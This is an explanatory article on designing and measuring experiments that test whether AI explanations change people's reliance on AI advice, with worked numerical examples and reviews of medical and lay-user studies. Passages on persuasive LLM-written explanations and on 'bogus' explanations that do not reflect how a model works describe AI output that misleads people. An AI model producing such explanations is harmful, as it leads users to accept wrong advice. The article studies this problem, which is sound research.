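# Designing experiments that compare people's decisions with and without AI explanations

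## What does an experiment with and without AI explanations compare?

Experiments on AI explanations measure how explaining an AI system's advice affects people's decisions. Participants judge a series of cases, seeing only the system's answer for some and both the answer and an explanation for others. The researchers then check the decisions against known correct answers. They run these experiments mostly because doctors and other professionals who work with AI advice have to catch its mistakes, and explanations might help.

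In such an experiment, a dermatologist might have to decide whether a mole in a photograph is a melanoma, which is a skin cancer, or a harmless nevus. The AI's prediction, "melanoma, 80%", appears next to the photograph. In one version of the experiment, she sees only this prediction. In the other, the screen also lists the features the system detected, such as black dots at the edge of the mole, and outlines them. She then gives her own diagnosis. If a biopsy has shown that the mole was harmless, the AI was wrong, and the researchers can see whether the explanation made her more or less likely to accept its prediction.

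Real studies come close to this. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, gave 116 clinicians an AI diagnosis, first without an explanation and later with named features and outlined regions. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 members of the British public a melanoma score from 0 to 100, a second score for how dependable the prediction was, and a map of the pixels that most influenced the prediction. All participants in the second study saw the same kind of panel, so the results don't show what the map added.

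### Recommendation, explanation, reliance and trust

A recommendation, or advice, is the answer or action that the AI system proposes for one case, here "melanoma". An explanation is anything on the screen meant to show the user what the recommendation is based on. Feature highlights mark the parts of the input that most influenced the output, such as pixels in an image or entries in a table. Other systems show similar cases, such as earlier moles with a confirmed diagnosis. Written reasons explain the basis in sentences, and large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, now write them fluently for both right and wrong answers. The "80%" is a confidence figure, which gives the user additional information, so a researcher who wants to study explanations should show it in both versions or in neither.

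Reliance is the behaviour of following the recommendation in one's final decision, while trust is an attitude, roughly a willingness to depend on the system. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that the two can differ, because people also follow advice to save time or reduce their workload. In the melanoma data, clinicians' trust ratings rose by 17.5% when explanations appeared, but the share of their diagnoses that matched the AI's rose only from 77.1% to 79.5%. Measuring trust alone would have suggested a much larger change in reliance.

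Overreliance means accepting a wrong recommendation, and researchers usually report it as the share of wrong recommendations that people accept. Underreliance means rejecting a correct recommendation. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones because one can tell them apart. The definition includes this ability because a person who accepts every recommendation will also appear to rely appropriately as long as the AI is right.

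### Three groups, three differences

The basic experiment has three groups who judge the same kind of cases. One group works without AI, one sees the recommendation only, and one sees the recommendation with an explanation. Each pair of groups answers a different question:

- Recommendation only against no AI: what does the advice do?
- Recommendation plus explanation against no AI: what does the whole package do, advice and reasons together?
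- Recommendation plus explanation against recommendation only: what does the explanation add?

Only the last comparison isolates the explanation, because both groups receive the same advice and differ only in whether reasons come with it.

The choice of comparison can change the conclusion. In the 2024 melanoma study, Chanda and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on melanomas and on nevi. It was 66.2% without AI, 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 73.2% with the diagnosis and an explanation. The explained diagnosis therefore gave a gain of seven points over unaided work, but about six of those points came with the diagnosis alone. The remaining 0.9 could easily be due to chance.

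*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, AAAI 2021) is an early and clear example of the three-group layout. Each of 300 people recruited online read 50 short descriptions of individuals. Half the participants judged whether each person earned more than a certain income, using census data. The other half judged whether each criminal defendant would reoffend within two years, using records from COMPAS, a risk-scoring system in American criminal justice. Within each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw the AI's prediction, and 50 saw the prediction and, as an explanation, a simple rule that was sufficient to produce it. The AI was right about 84% of the time on income and 69% on reoffending.

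On the income task, participants were more accurate with the AI's prediction than unaided, whether or not the prediction came with its rule. The difference between the two kinds of help was not statistically significant. Participants followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some ability to detect its errors, but the researchers found no sign that the rule improved this ability. They warn that without the prediction-only group, a reader would have seen people with explained advice do better than people with no advice and would have credited the explanation.

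Alufaisan and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small benefit of the rules. They also tested only one type of explanation, and only on lay people. They needed the no-AI group to see how little the advice itself helped on the reoffending task. Unaided participants got 63.7% right, and AI advice, with or without explanations, did not change that significantly, even though the AI alone was more accurate.

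### Why average accuracy is not enough

Explanations are supposed to expose the AI's errors. A wrong recommendation should often come with a weak or odd reason, so the user will notice and look at the case again. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) discusses both this hope and a rival prediction, that the presence of an explanation raises trust whatever its quality. If that is right, explanations make people accept more advice, both good and bad.

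These two accounts describe opposite effects on safety but can produce the same average. Suppose an AI advises on 100 yes-or-no cases and is right on 80. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| | Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 64 | 12 | 72 |
| With reasons that merely persuade | 72 | 16 | 76 |
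| With reasons that expose errors | 64 | 8 | 76 |

Both kinds of explanation raise accuracy by four points, but the persuasive one increases overreliance by a third while the other cuts it by a third. The persuasive explanation still improves accuracy because the AI is right so often that accepting more of its advice helps more than it hurts. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the better performance with explanations reported in several studies may likewise reflect blind trust in a system that is more accurate than its users.

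An unchanged average can also hide opposing effects. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people made yes-or-no judgements about incomes and student grades. Some saw only an LLM's prediction, while others also saw an explanation that the LLM had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy did not differ meaningfully between the groups, but people followed the AI more when it gave written reasons, whether it was right or wrong. The gains when it was right roughly cancelled the losses when it was wrong. This pattern fits the rival prediction, though it comes from lay people on two tasks.

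Separate figures for right and wrong advice can also suggest that explanations help people judge the advice. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people logic questions from the American law school admission test. Participants who saw only the AI's answer agreed with 62.5% of its correct answers and replaced 27.5% of its wrong answers with the right one. For participants who also read LLM-written explanations, the figures were 89.2% and 47.5%. If the explanations had only made people more likely to agree with the AI, participants would not have corrected more of its errors. But the group with explanations still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected, and each group had only 20 people.

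Researchers can see none of this unless the study includes cases where the AI is wrong. If the AI is always right, the participants who trust it most readily score best. Cohen and colleagues therefore chose questions so that each participant saw six correct and four incorrect AI answers, without altering the answers themselves. The 2024 melanoma study had fewer errors per participant, because each clinician judged 14 different moles and an AI with a balanced accuracy of 81% gets about three of those wrong. Agreement with wrong diagnoses rose from 63% to 67.9% when explanations were added, but the 95% confidence interval for the change ran from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9, so the explanations may or may not have increased overreliance.

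### Making the comparison fair

If the dermatologists could choose their own version of the screen and the keener ones chose the explanations, any difference in accuracy might come from the doctors rather than the explanations. Random assignment prevents this because only chance determines who sees which version. Skill, age and enthusiasm then balance out between the groups on average, and statistical tests can estimate how large a difference would remain by chance alone.

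In a between-subject design, each person takes part in only one condition. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to four groups of 23 to 30. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients. The researchers acknowledge that with groups of that size, one may still end up with better radiologists by chance.

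A within-subject design avoids that problem by comparing each person's decisions across all conditions, but earlier rounds can affect later ones. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 moles with an AI diagnosis but no explanation, then diagnosed the same moles with explanations at least two weeks later. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Because the explanations always came second, practice or a faint memory of the images could account for part of the rise. The researchers cite evidence that physicians remember medical images poorly, which makes memory a less likely cause but doesn't rule out practice. Reversing the order for half the participants would have controlled for much of this order effect.

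Order is a confound here because it varies along with the factor under test, so its effect can be mistaken for that factor's effect. Differences in what the screen shows can also be confounds. In the 2024 melanoma study, only the diagnoses with explanations came with labels for strong or weak evidence. If clinicians grew more confident, the labels may have contributed as well as the reasons.

The radiology experiment has a confound that random assignment could not remove. Radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning from an LLM scored 7.2 percentage points higher than those who got its standard output, a diagnosis with little or no explanation. But the researchers had prompted the LLM differently for each group, which also changed its diagnoses. The LLM was right on 80% of the patients with step-by-step reasoning and 75% with the standard output, so a radiologist who copied the AI would have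 gained five points. The step-by-step output was also about three times as long as the standard output. Spitzer and colleagues report that the advantage remains after they adjust statistically for whether the LLM was correct. When they kept only the patients on whom the LLM was equally right or wrong in every group, they found no significant effect, although this also removed cases in which the AI's help made more of a difference. The experiment is good evidence about which prompt helps radiologists more, but weaker evidence about the effect of the explanations themselves.

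An effect modifier, by contrast, is a circumstance that changes the size or even the direction of the explanation's effect. Researchers can study it by reporting the effect separately for each circumstance. The type of task is a likely effect modifier. Cohen and colleagues found a large benefit of LLM explanations on the logic questions and no significant benefit on visual puzzles that asked people to work out the missing panel of a pattern. The task may not be the reason for this difference, because different people did the two tasks and different AI models supplied the advice. To show that the task is responsible, an experiment would have to vary it while holding the model and the participants' backgrounds constant.

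Confirmation bias and explanation mismatch can also distort a comparison, even when the groups are well matched. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret or weigh evidence in ways that favour existing beliefs. A dermatologist who suspects melanoma may search an outlined region, find a worrying feature and assume that the AI relied on it, although the outline shows only where the influential pixels were. Explanation mismatch occurs when an explanation does not fit the model's actual computation, the facts of the case, or the user's expectations and knowledge. A written explanation might cite an irregular pattern in the mole when a ruler at the edge of the photograph had tipped the model towards melanoma.

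## How is overreliance measured?

Researchers measure overreliance in several ways, and the same decisions can look better on one measure and worse on another. In an invented example, people answer 100 yes/no questions twice, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's advice. The advice is right on 80 questions and wrong on 20. Alone, people correctly answer 48 of the 80 and 12 of the 20, so they score 60% overall.

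The person and the AI disagree on 44 questions. The AI is right on 32 of them, and the person is right on the other 12. Nobody in the example changes an answer that matches the AI's, so only these 44 answers can change. People who see only a recommendation switch to the correct answer on 16 of the 32 questions and keep their own correct answer on 9 of the 12. People who also see an explanation switch on 24 of the 32 and keep their answer on 6 of the 12. Accuracy is therefore 73% without explanations (48 + 16 + 9) and 78% with them (48 + 24 + 6).

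### Agreement, switching and accepting wrong advice

The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the advice. In the example, it rises from 75% to 86% when people see explanations. But in 56 of the 75 matches without explanations, the person had chosen the same answer as the AI before seeing its advice. Both were right on 48 of these questions and wrong on 8. For this reason, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, argue that agreement cannot show whether the AI influenced anyone. They analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four medical studies. Agreement with the AI reached 81%, but the AI's effect on the quality of decisions varied a lot between the studies.

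The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. In the example, it rises from 43% (19 of 44) to 68% (30 of 44). Campagner and colleagues instead divide the switches by all recommendations, which would give 19% and 30% for the same behaviour. For numerical estimates, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves from her first estimate divided by the distance between that estimate and the advice. Someone who first says 40, sees the advice "60" and settles on 45 has moved 5 of the 20 points, so the weight is 0.25. Neither measure shows whether the change was an improvement.

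The usual measure of overreliance is the share of wrong advice that people accept, which takes correctness into account. With explanations, this share rises from 55% (11 of 20) to 70% (14 of 20), adding three mistakes. People also reject only 10% of the right advice instead of 20%, which adds eight correct answers. The explanations therefore increase both overreliance and accuracy.

This measure still includes mistakes that the AI did not cause. In 8 of the 11 cases without explanations, the wrong advice matched a wrong answer the person had already given. The result therefore depends on people's skill at the task as well as on how they treat advice. If they had started out right on only 4 of the 20 questions with wrong advice and had still kept three-quarters of those right answers, they would have accepted the wrong advice on 17 of the 20, or 85%. They would have looked far more overreliant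 even though they responded to disagreement in the same way.

Some researchers combine acceptance of right advice and rejection of wrong advice into one score for appropriate reliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode the AI when it was wrong 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper also found no sign that the explanations' effect on following advice depended on whether the advice was right. It therefore warns against reading the higher score as evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong.

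### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with shared answers by recording an initial judgement and counting only certain disagreements. They define two rates:

- Relative AI reliance = cases in which the person switches from a wrong answer to right advice ÷ all cases in which the person is initially wrong and the advice is right.
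- Relative self-reliance = cases in which the person keeps a right answer against wrong advice ÷ all cases in which the person is initially right and the advice is wrong.

Both rates range from 0% to 100%, and higher is better. In the example, relative AI reliance rises from 50% to 75% with explanations, while relative self-reliance falls from 75% to 50%. People correct more of their own mistakes, but they also give up a right answer on 6 questions instead of 3.

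The same figures show whether people can tell good advice from bad. Without explanations, people adopt the AI's answer in 50% of disagreements where the AI is right and 25% of those where it is wrong. With explanations, these rates rise to 75% and 50%. The gap is 25 points in both cases, so the explanations made people more likely to follow the AI but not noticeably better at spotting its errors.

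Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases in which the person's first answer matches the AI's advice, for two reasons. If she keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself. If she changes it, they do not consider the change reliance at all. They also give an ethical reason for recording the first answer, which is that it matters whether the AI led a doctor to make a mistake or she would have made it anyway. The drawback of leaving out these cases is that an explanation can also help when the person and the AI are both wrong. It might reveal such poor reasoning that she drops the shared mistake, and this success would not count towards either rate.

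### Eight patterns and three sets of labels

The initial judgement, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) describes how three schools of thought label these patterns. The traditional view is based only on the advice and the final decision. The appropriateness view is that of Schemmer and colleagues. The dominance view, which Federico Cabitza and colleagues proposed in 2023, is based on whether the AI's influence improved or harmed the decision. The last column gives the number of cases in the invented example, without and then with explanations.

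| Initial | Advice | Final | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | Overreliance | not counted | Detrimental reliance | 8 → 8 |
| wrong | wrong | right | Appropriate reliance | not counted | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 → 0 |
| wrong | right | wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 16 → 8 |
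| wrong | right | right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 16 → 24 |
| right | wrong | wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 3 → 6 |
| right | wrong | right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 9 → 6 |
| right | right | wrong | Underreliance | not counted | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 → 0 |
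| right | right | right | Appropriate reliance | not counted | Beneficial reliance | 48 → 48 |

The labels are easy to confuse. In the dominance view, "over-reliance" means only that the AI's answer prevailed over the person's. "Beneficial over-reliance" therefore means that a person with a wrong answer adopted correct advice, which is what designers of AI advice hope for. In tasks with more than two possible answers, a person can also reject the AI's wrong answer and choose a different wrong one. The traditional column would still label that case overreliance.

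The dominance view also has its own measures, which are odds ratios. One of them, automation bias, compares how often people give up right answers for wrong advice with how often they keep them:

Automation bias = [D ÷ (N − D)] ÷ [K ÷ (N − K)]

D is the number of right answers that people drop for wrong advice, K is the number they keep despite wrong advice, and N is the total number of cases. A value above 1 means that people give in to wrong advice more often than they resist it. In the example, the value rises from 0.31 to 1.00. The corresponding ratio for right advice compares how often people keep a wrong answer with how often they correct it. In the example, it falls from 1.00 to 0.28. Campagner and colleagues call this second ratio self-anchoring bias. They found a value of 6.94 for decisions about MRI scans, which means those clinicians kept wrong answers far more often than they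 let the AI correct them.

Campagner and colleagues also criticise relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance for using only a fraction of the data, which makes the estimates less precise. This is a problem, since self-reliance in the example is calculated from just 12 of the 100 cases. But an odds ratio calculated from the same 12 cases would be about as uncertain.

### The measures in real experiments

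Schemmer and colleagues tested their two rates on 200 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each participant read 16 reviews, gave a first answer, saw the AI's advice and could then revise. Half the participants also saw the words that had most influenced the AI, coloured to show the direction and strength of the influence. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers selected reviews so that it was right on only half, which gave them plenty of errors to study.

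Relative AI reliance rose from 29.6% without the highlighted words to 38.9% with them, a borderline significant increase. Relative self-reliance was 71.9% without them and 69.5% with them, not a significant difference. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that people did not simply follow more advice of every kind, because self-reliance would then have fallen significantly. But the reported test result implies a 95% confidence interval for the change in self-reliance from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 5, so the data don't rule out a fall as large as the rise in AI reliance.

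Participants who saw highlighted words were 2.5 points more accurate in their final answers than in the first answers they gave alone, while those who did not were 1.6 points less accurate. Neither group improved significantly. Schemmer and colleagues define appropriate reliance as the person and AI together outperforming either one alone, so neither group achieved it by their definition.

*Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* describes an image classification experiment with 126 people in which explanations shown with confidence scores increased relative self-reliance and reduced relative AI reliance. People kept more of their right answers but also rejected more good advice, the reverse of the invented example. Because explanations and confidence scores were tested together, either could be responsible. Casolin and colleagues compared highlighted features, similar examples and a combination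 of both in a study with 274 participants. None improved any form of reliance compared with advice alone, and people who saw examples relied more on wrong advice.

### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

All the measures so far judge a decision by whether the advice turned out to be right. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this leads to contradictions. In the example, people without explanations score 73% and the AI alone scores 80%, so people would have done better to follow it every time, which suggests underreliance. But they also accept 55% of its wrong advice, which suggests overreliance. Judging by results is also unfair when nobody could have foreseen the error. Schemmer and colleagues note that if an AI's errors are random, the best policy is always to follow whichever is more accurate on average, the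 person or the AI.

Guo and colleagues therefore compare real people with an ideal decision-maker who knows the probabilities and always chooses the better option. They treat each case as a choice between the person's own answer and the AI's. The reliance level, γ, is the probability of choosing the AI's answer when the two differ:

γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer)

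In the yes/no example this is the same as the switch rate. People overrely if their γ is higher than the ideal decision-maker's and underrely if it is lower. The framework then uses four average scores:

- The rational baseline, R₀, is the better of two simple policies, always following the person or always following the AI.
- The rational benchmark, R, is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and chooses the answer with the higher expected score.
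- The mis-reliant benchmark, Rₘ, is the best score that this ideal decision-maker could reach if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real participants did.
- The behavioural score, B, is what the real participants achieved.

The difference R − R₀ is the most that combining the two sets of answers could add. Guo and colleagues use it as a unit and split the participants' shortfall into two parts:

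Reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀)

Discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

In the invented example, suppose the ideal decision-maker can always tell which answer is right when the two differ. She then misses only the 8 questions that both get wrong, so R is 92%. If she may follow the AI on only 19 of the 44 disagreements, she chooses 19 of the 32 where the AI is right. Her score is then 48 + 19 + 12 = 79%.

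| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level γ | 43% | 68% |
| Rational baseline R₀ | 80% | 80% |
| Rational benchmark R | 92% | 92% |
| Mis-reliant benchmark Rₘ | 79% | 90% |
| Behavioural score B | 73% | 78% |
| Reliance loss | 13 ÷ 12 = 1.08 | 2 ÷ 12 = 0.17 |
| Discrimination loss | 6 ÷ 12 = 0.50 | 12 ÷ 12 = 1.00 |

The ideal reliance level is 73% (32 of 44). By this definition both groups underrely on the AI, even though they accept more than half of its wrong advice. The explanations bring people close to the ideal level, so the reliance loss almost disappears. People are no worse at telling right advice from wrong, since the gap is still 25 points, but the discrimination loss doubles because someone with perfect judgement could score 90% at the higher reliance level, up from 79% at the lower one.

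These numbers depend heavily on what the ideal decision-maker can know. If the cases gave no hint of which answer was right, she would do best to follow the AI in every disagreement, because it is right in 32 of 44. The benchmark would then be 80%, the same as the baseline, and the formulas would divide by zero. Real tasks lie between having no such information and having perfect information. Guo and colleagues estimate an upper limit for the benchmark by treating the outcome of each observed case as predictable. For a lower limit, they group similar cases and let the ideal decision-maker know only how often each answer is right within a group.

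Campagner and colleagues object that people score better under the framework for adopting right advice but not for rejecting wrong advice. The objection is fair for the reliance level alone, but discrimination loss does include wrong advice, because each wrong recommendation that people follow lowers B.

### What the framework adds to an earlier experiment

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were, so that each could make up for the other's mistakes. People with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not improve their performance further. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong, which looks like a clear case of overreliance.

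Guo and colleagues reanalysed the part of the experiment that used multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test. Participants saw either no explanation, an explanation of the AI's top answer, explanations of its top two answers, or a version that varied between one and two. All four groups beat the rational baseline but closed only a small part of the gap to the benchmark. They followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but the resulting loss was very small. Most of their shortfall was discrimination loss, and none of the explanations significantly reduced either loss. The pattern was the same under the upper and lower estimates of the benchmark, so it does not depend on assuming that the ideal decision-maker has perfect foresight.

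The reanalysis changes the practical conclusion because it found that people followed about the right amount of the AI's advice, but often the wrong pieces of it. A general warning about the AI's accuracy might help people who trust it too much, but it would have helped little here. Guo and colleagues suggest explanations that help users recognise where the AI is likely to succeed or fail, instead of only describing how it reached its answer.

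They also reanalysed a 2019 experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan on fake hotel reviews. Telling people how accurate the AI was led to a smaller discrimination loss than highlighting influential words did, with a similar reliance loss. But the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their answers. Such an experiment can hardly show people with AI outperforming the AI alone, whatever explanations it uses. Researchers can check for this by calculating the baseline and the benchmark from pilot data.

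### Would an explanation help a fully rational user?

Guo and colleagues state in a footnote that explanations would not change the decisions of a fully rational user. They call an explanation a "garbling" of the case and the recommendation, which in decision theory means that one could produce it from those two things alone, perhaps with random noise. A user who has already drawn every correct conclusion from them would learn nothing new from the explanation. The argument is valid, but it depends on assumptions that rarely hold for real users.

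One assumption is that the user notices and understands everything in the case without effort. But a tired dermatologist may overlook the black dots at the edge of a mole until the AI outlines them, even though they are visible in the photograph. Similarly, the correct answer to a logic question follows from the text, but most people still benefit from seeing a proof.

The user must also know how accurate the AI is on every kind of case. For example, if an explanation shows that a ruler in the photograph influenced the diagnosis, the user could already see the ruler, but couldn't tell from one photograph and one diagnosis that the model reacts to rulers. The explanation therefore gives the user a good reason to doubt the advice, and would be redundant only if they already knew the model's error rate on photographs with rulers.

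Explanations can also bring in outside information, such as earlier moles with confirmed diagnoses or a medical fact that an LLM mentions in its written reasons. Only someone who already knew how all such features relate to the diagnosis would gain nothing from them. Finally, the framework lets the user choose only between her own answer and the AI's. On a multiple-choice question, an explanation might lead her to a correct third answer when both of those are wrong.

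The claim is therefore true of the ideal user but gives little indication of whether explanations help real users. Guo and colleagues themselves list explanations among the possible remedies for people who process information poorly. Their argument is most useful for planning a study, because it implies that a helpful explanation must make up for something the user has missed in the case or does not know about the AI. Researchers can then test for that gap.

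### What published studies measure

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through people's behaviour. Most of these appeared between 2023 and 2025. Many used several measures:

| Measure | Experiments (of 22) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Overreliance | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
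| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
| Underreliance | 8 |
| Agreement rate | 8 |
| Switch rate | 8 |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 5 |

Ten of the experiments use the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. Twenty recorded an initial judgement in at least part of the work, and four used a one-step procedure, some of them alongside a two-step one. Raees and Papangelis call the two-step procedure a standard in recent research, although asking for an initial judgement can itself change how people use the advice. Their figures probably overstate how common the procedure is, because they excluded experiments that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, and researchers who want only accuracy or agreement don't need an initial judgement.

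Overreliance has no fixed formula. Raees and Papangelis define it in their appendix as the number of right initial answers that people change to wrong ones because of the advice, divided by all initial disagreements. In the invented example, this gives 7% without explanations and 14% with them. Measuring the share of wrong advice that people accept gives 55% and 70%. If we count only cases where people started out right and the advice was wrong, the figures are 25% and 50%. All three calculations use the same decisions and show that overreliance increased, but comparing the percentages across papers could be badly misleading.

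These measures also require a definite recommendation and a known correct answer. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that LLMs often provide neither. An LLM may argue for both options, or a user may find its argument convincing but still reject its recommendation. In a long conversation, early suggestions may shape the user's thinking before she has formed her own judgement. For such uses, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the AI's text people adopt and how this changes over the conversation. They also suggest checking whether people achieve what they wanted, which may take days or weeks to find out.

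### Why trust questionnaires cannot replace behaviour

In 20 of the 22 experiments in the review, participants also gave ratings, such as how confident they were or how much they trusted the AI. Ratings are easy to collect, but a trust score usually covers the system as a whole, while whether someone should rely on the AI depends on the case. Two people can give the same rating even if one catches most of the AI's errors and the other accepts them all.

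In the hotel review experiment, relative AI reliance rose by nine points when words were highlighted, but average trust stayed about the same, at 4.40 out of 7 with highlighting and 4.45 without. In the 2024 melanoma study, by contrast, trust rose a lot and agreement rose only slightly.

People's self-reported reliance on AI correlates moderately with their behavior. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between how much participants said they relied on the AI and how often they followed its recommendations, which means self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. Even a perfect correlation would not have shown whether the advice they followed was correct. The ratings did help describe how people worked with the system. They tended to be higher among participants who used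 the AI's explanations and lower among those who used the underlying evidence.

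## Which groups and which order of steps isolate the effect of an explanation?

Comparing decisions with and without an explanation shows whether the explanation made a difference, but not why. A dermatologist who reads four sentences explaining an AI's diagnosis of a mole learns the AI's stated reasons, but she also spends longer on the case and may trust the AI more because it writes well. The extra time or trust could change her decision even if the reasons were worthless. Researchers can separate these influences by adding control groups. They must also decide whether she gives her own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, which affects what they can measure and may affect how she uses the advice.

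### Controls for what comes with the reasons

| What the explanation adds besides its reasons | Control |
|---|---|
| The look of a justified answer | A placebo explanation, which resembles a reason but contains no useful information about the case |
| More text and more time on the case | Neutral text of the same length, such as general facts about moles |
| A confidence figure | The same figure in every group |

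In the invented example of 100 yes/no questions, people accepted 55% of the wrong advice without explanations and 70% with them. Suppose a third group received placebo explanations and accepted 65%. The mere presence of a justification would then account for 10 of the 15 points, and its content for the other 5. A hospital deciding whether to switch explanations on needs only the 15-point total, but a researcher who claims that people weigh the AI's reasons has to show that real explanations work differently from placebo ones.

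The idea of a placebo explanation comes from social psychology, where researchers found that people comply more often with a request that comes with a reason, even an empty one. In the best-known example, someone asks to use a photocopier "because I have to make copies". *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and Krémer, 2019) tested whether the same happens with AI. Thirty people used a prototype that recommended food, with no explanation, a placebo explanation or a real one. They reported similar levels of trust with the placebo and the real explanation. With about ten people per group, the study could have missed a sizeable difference, and trust ratings don't show whether anyone followed the advice.

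A more recent experiment, in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), used real explanations as placebos by swapping them between cases. Participants had to judge how large a model's error was. All of them saw the input data, each feature's contribution to the prediction and some performance figures. One group saw nothing else, another also read an LLM's written explanation of the case, and a third read an explanation that the LLM had written for a different case. The groups answered correctly 45.0%, 47.9% and 45.8% of the time, and these differences were not significant. Confidence rose significantly with the real explanations and almost significantly with the swapped ones (p = 0.051), with no significant difference between the two. Without the placebo group, the researchers might have credited the rise in confidence to the reasons in the explanations. The accuracy results are less informative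 because the odds of a correct answer with a real explanation could have been anywhere from 0.68 to 2.28 times the odds without one, so the experiment could have missed a useful benefit.

Swapping lets the same texts appear in both groups, so length, vocabulary and tone are equal on average. But a swapped explanation can give readers a reason to distrust the AI if they notice that it doesn't match the case. For example, it may mention a ragged border when the mole in the photograph has a smooth one.

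Bad placebo explanations can lower people's reliance on the AI. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) reports an image classification experiment in which people underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess which Eurovision songs had won. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave "bogus" explanations, which were plausible but did not reflect how it worked, than when it gave none. If a placebo puts people off, comparing real explanations with it will make them look more persuasive than they are. Researchers can detect this by keeping a group that sees only the recommendation, and they can ask people in a pilot study whether the placebo texts seem odd.

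Neutral text, such as a paragraph on how doctors photograph moles, controls only for the time it takes to read an explanation of the same length. It doesn't control for the appearance of a justified answer, because nobody would mistake it for a reason. Neutral text would have helped in the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, in which the step-by-step reasoning was about three times as long as the standard output. Researchers can also require every group to spend the same minimum time on a case. Adjusting for reading time in the statistical analysis is riskier. The explanation changes how long people read, so the adjustment can remove part of the effect that researchers want to measure.

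Researchers who also want to study the effect of the confidence figure can use four groups: figure only, explanation only, both, and neither. Words such as "clearly" in a written explanation can also convey confidence, even when people with and without the explanation see the same percentage.

### What one step hides and two steps may change

In a two-step procedure, people answer first, then see the AI's output and may revise their answer. Researchers need the first answer to calculate each person's relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. But giving an answer may make people want to stick to it. This would be anchoring, a pull towards the first answer a person has given or seen. Anchoring can occur without confirmation bias, in which people read evidence selectively. Answering first may also make people think harder about the case, so they notice more when the advice arrives.

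A one-step procedure more closely resembles much everyday use of AI. Someone who sends a chatbot a photograph of a mole rarely writes down her own diagnosis first. But when a participant's answer matches the AI's, researchers can't tell whether she deferred to it or would have given the same answer anyway.

A randomly assigned group without AI solves part of this problem. In the invented example, people working alone gave the AI's answer on 56 of the 100 questions, and people who saw its recommendations did so on 75. If these were separate groups in a one-step experiment, the advice would have produced 19 additional matches. People working alone would have disagreed with the AI on the other 44 questions. If the advice never drove anyone away from an answer they would have given alone, the switch rate is 19 ÷ 44, or 43%, the same as in the two-step version. Similarly, people who saw the advice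 accepted 11 of the 20 wrong recommendations, but people working alone would have matched 8, so the advice caused only 3 of the 11. These group averages do not show which individual deferred on which question.

### An early comparison with radiologists

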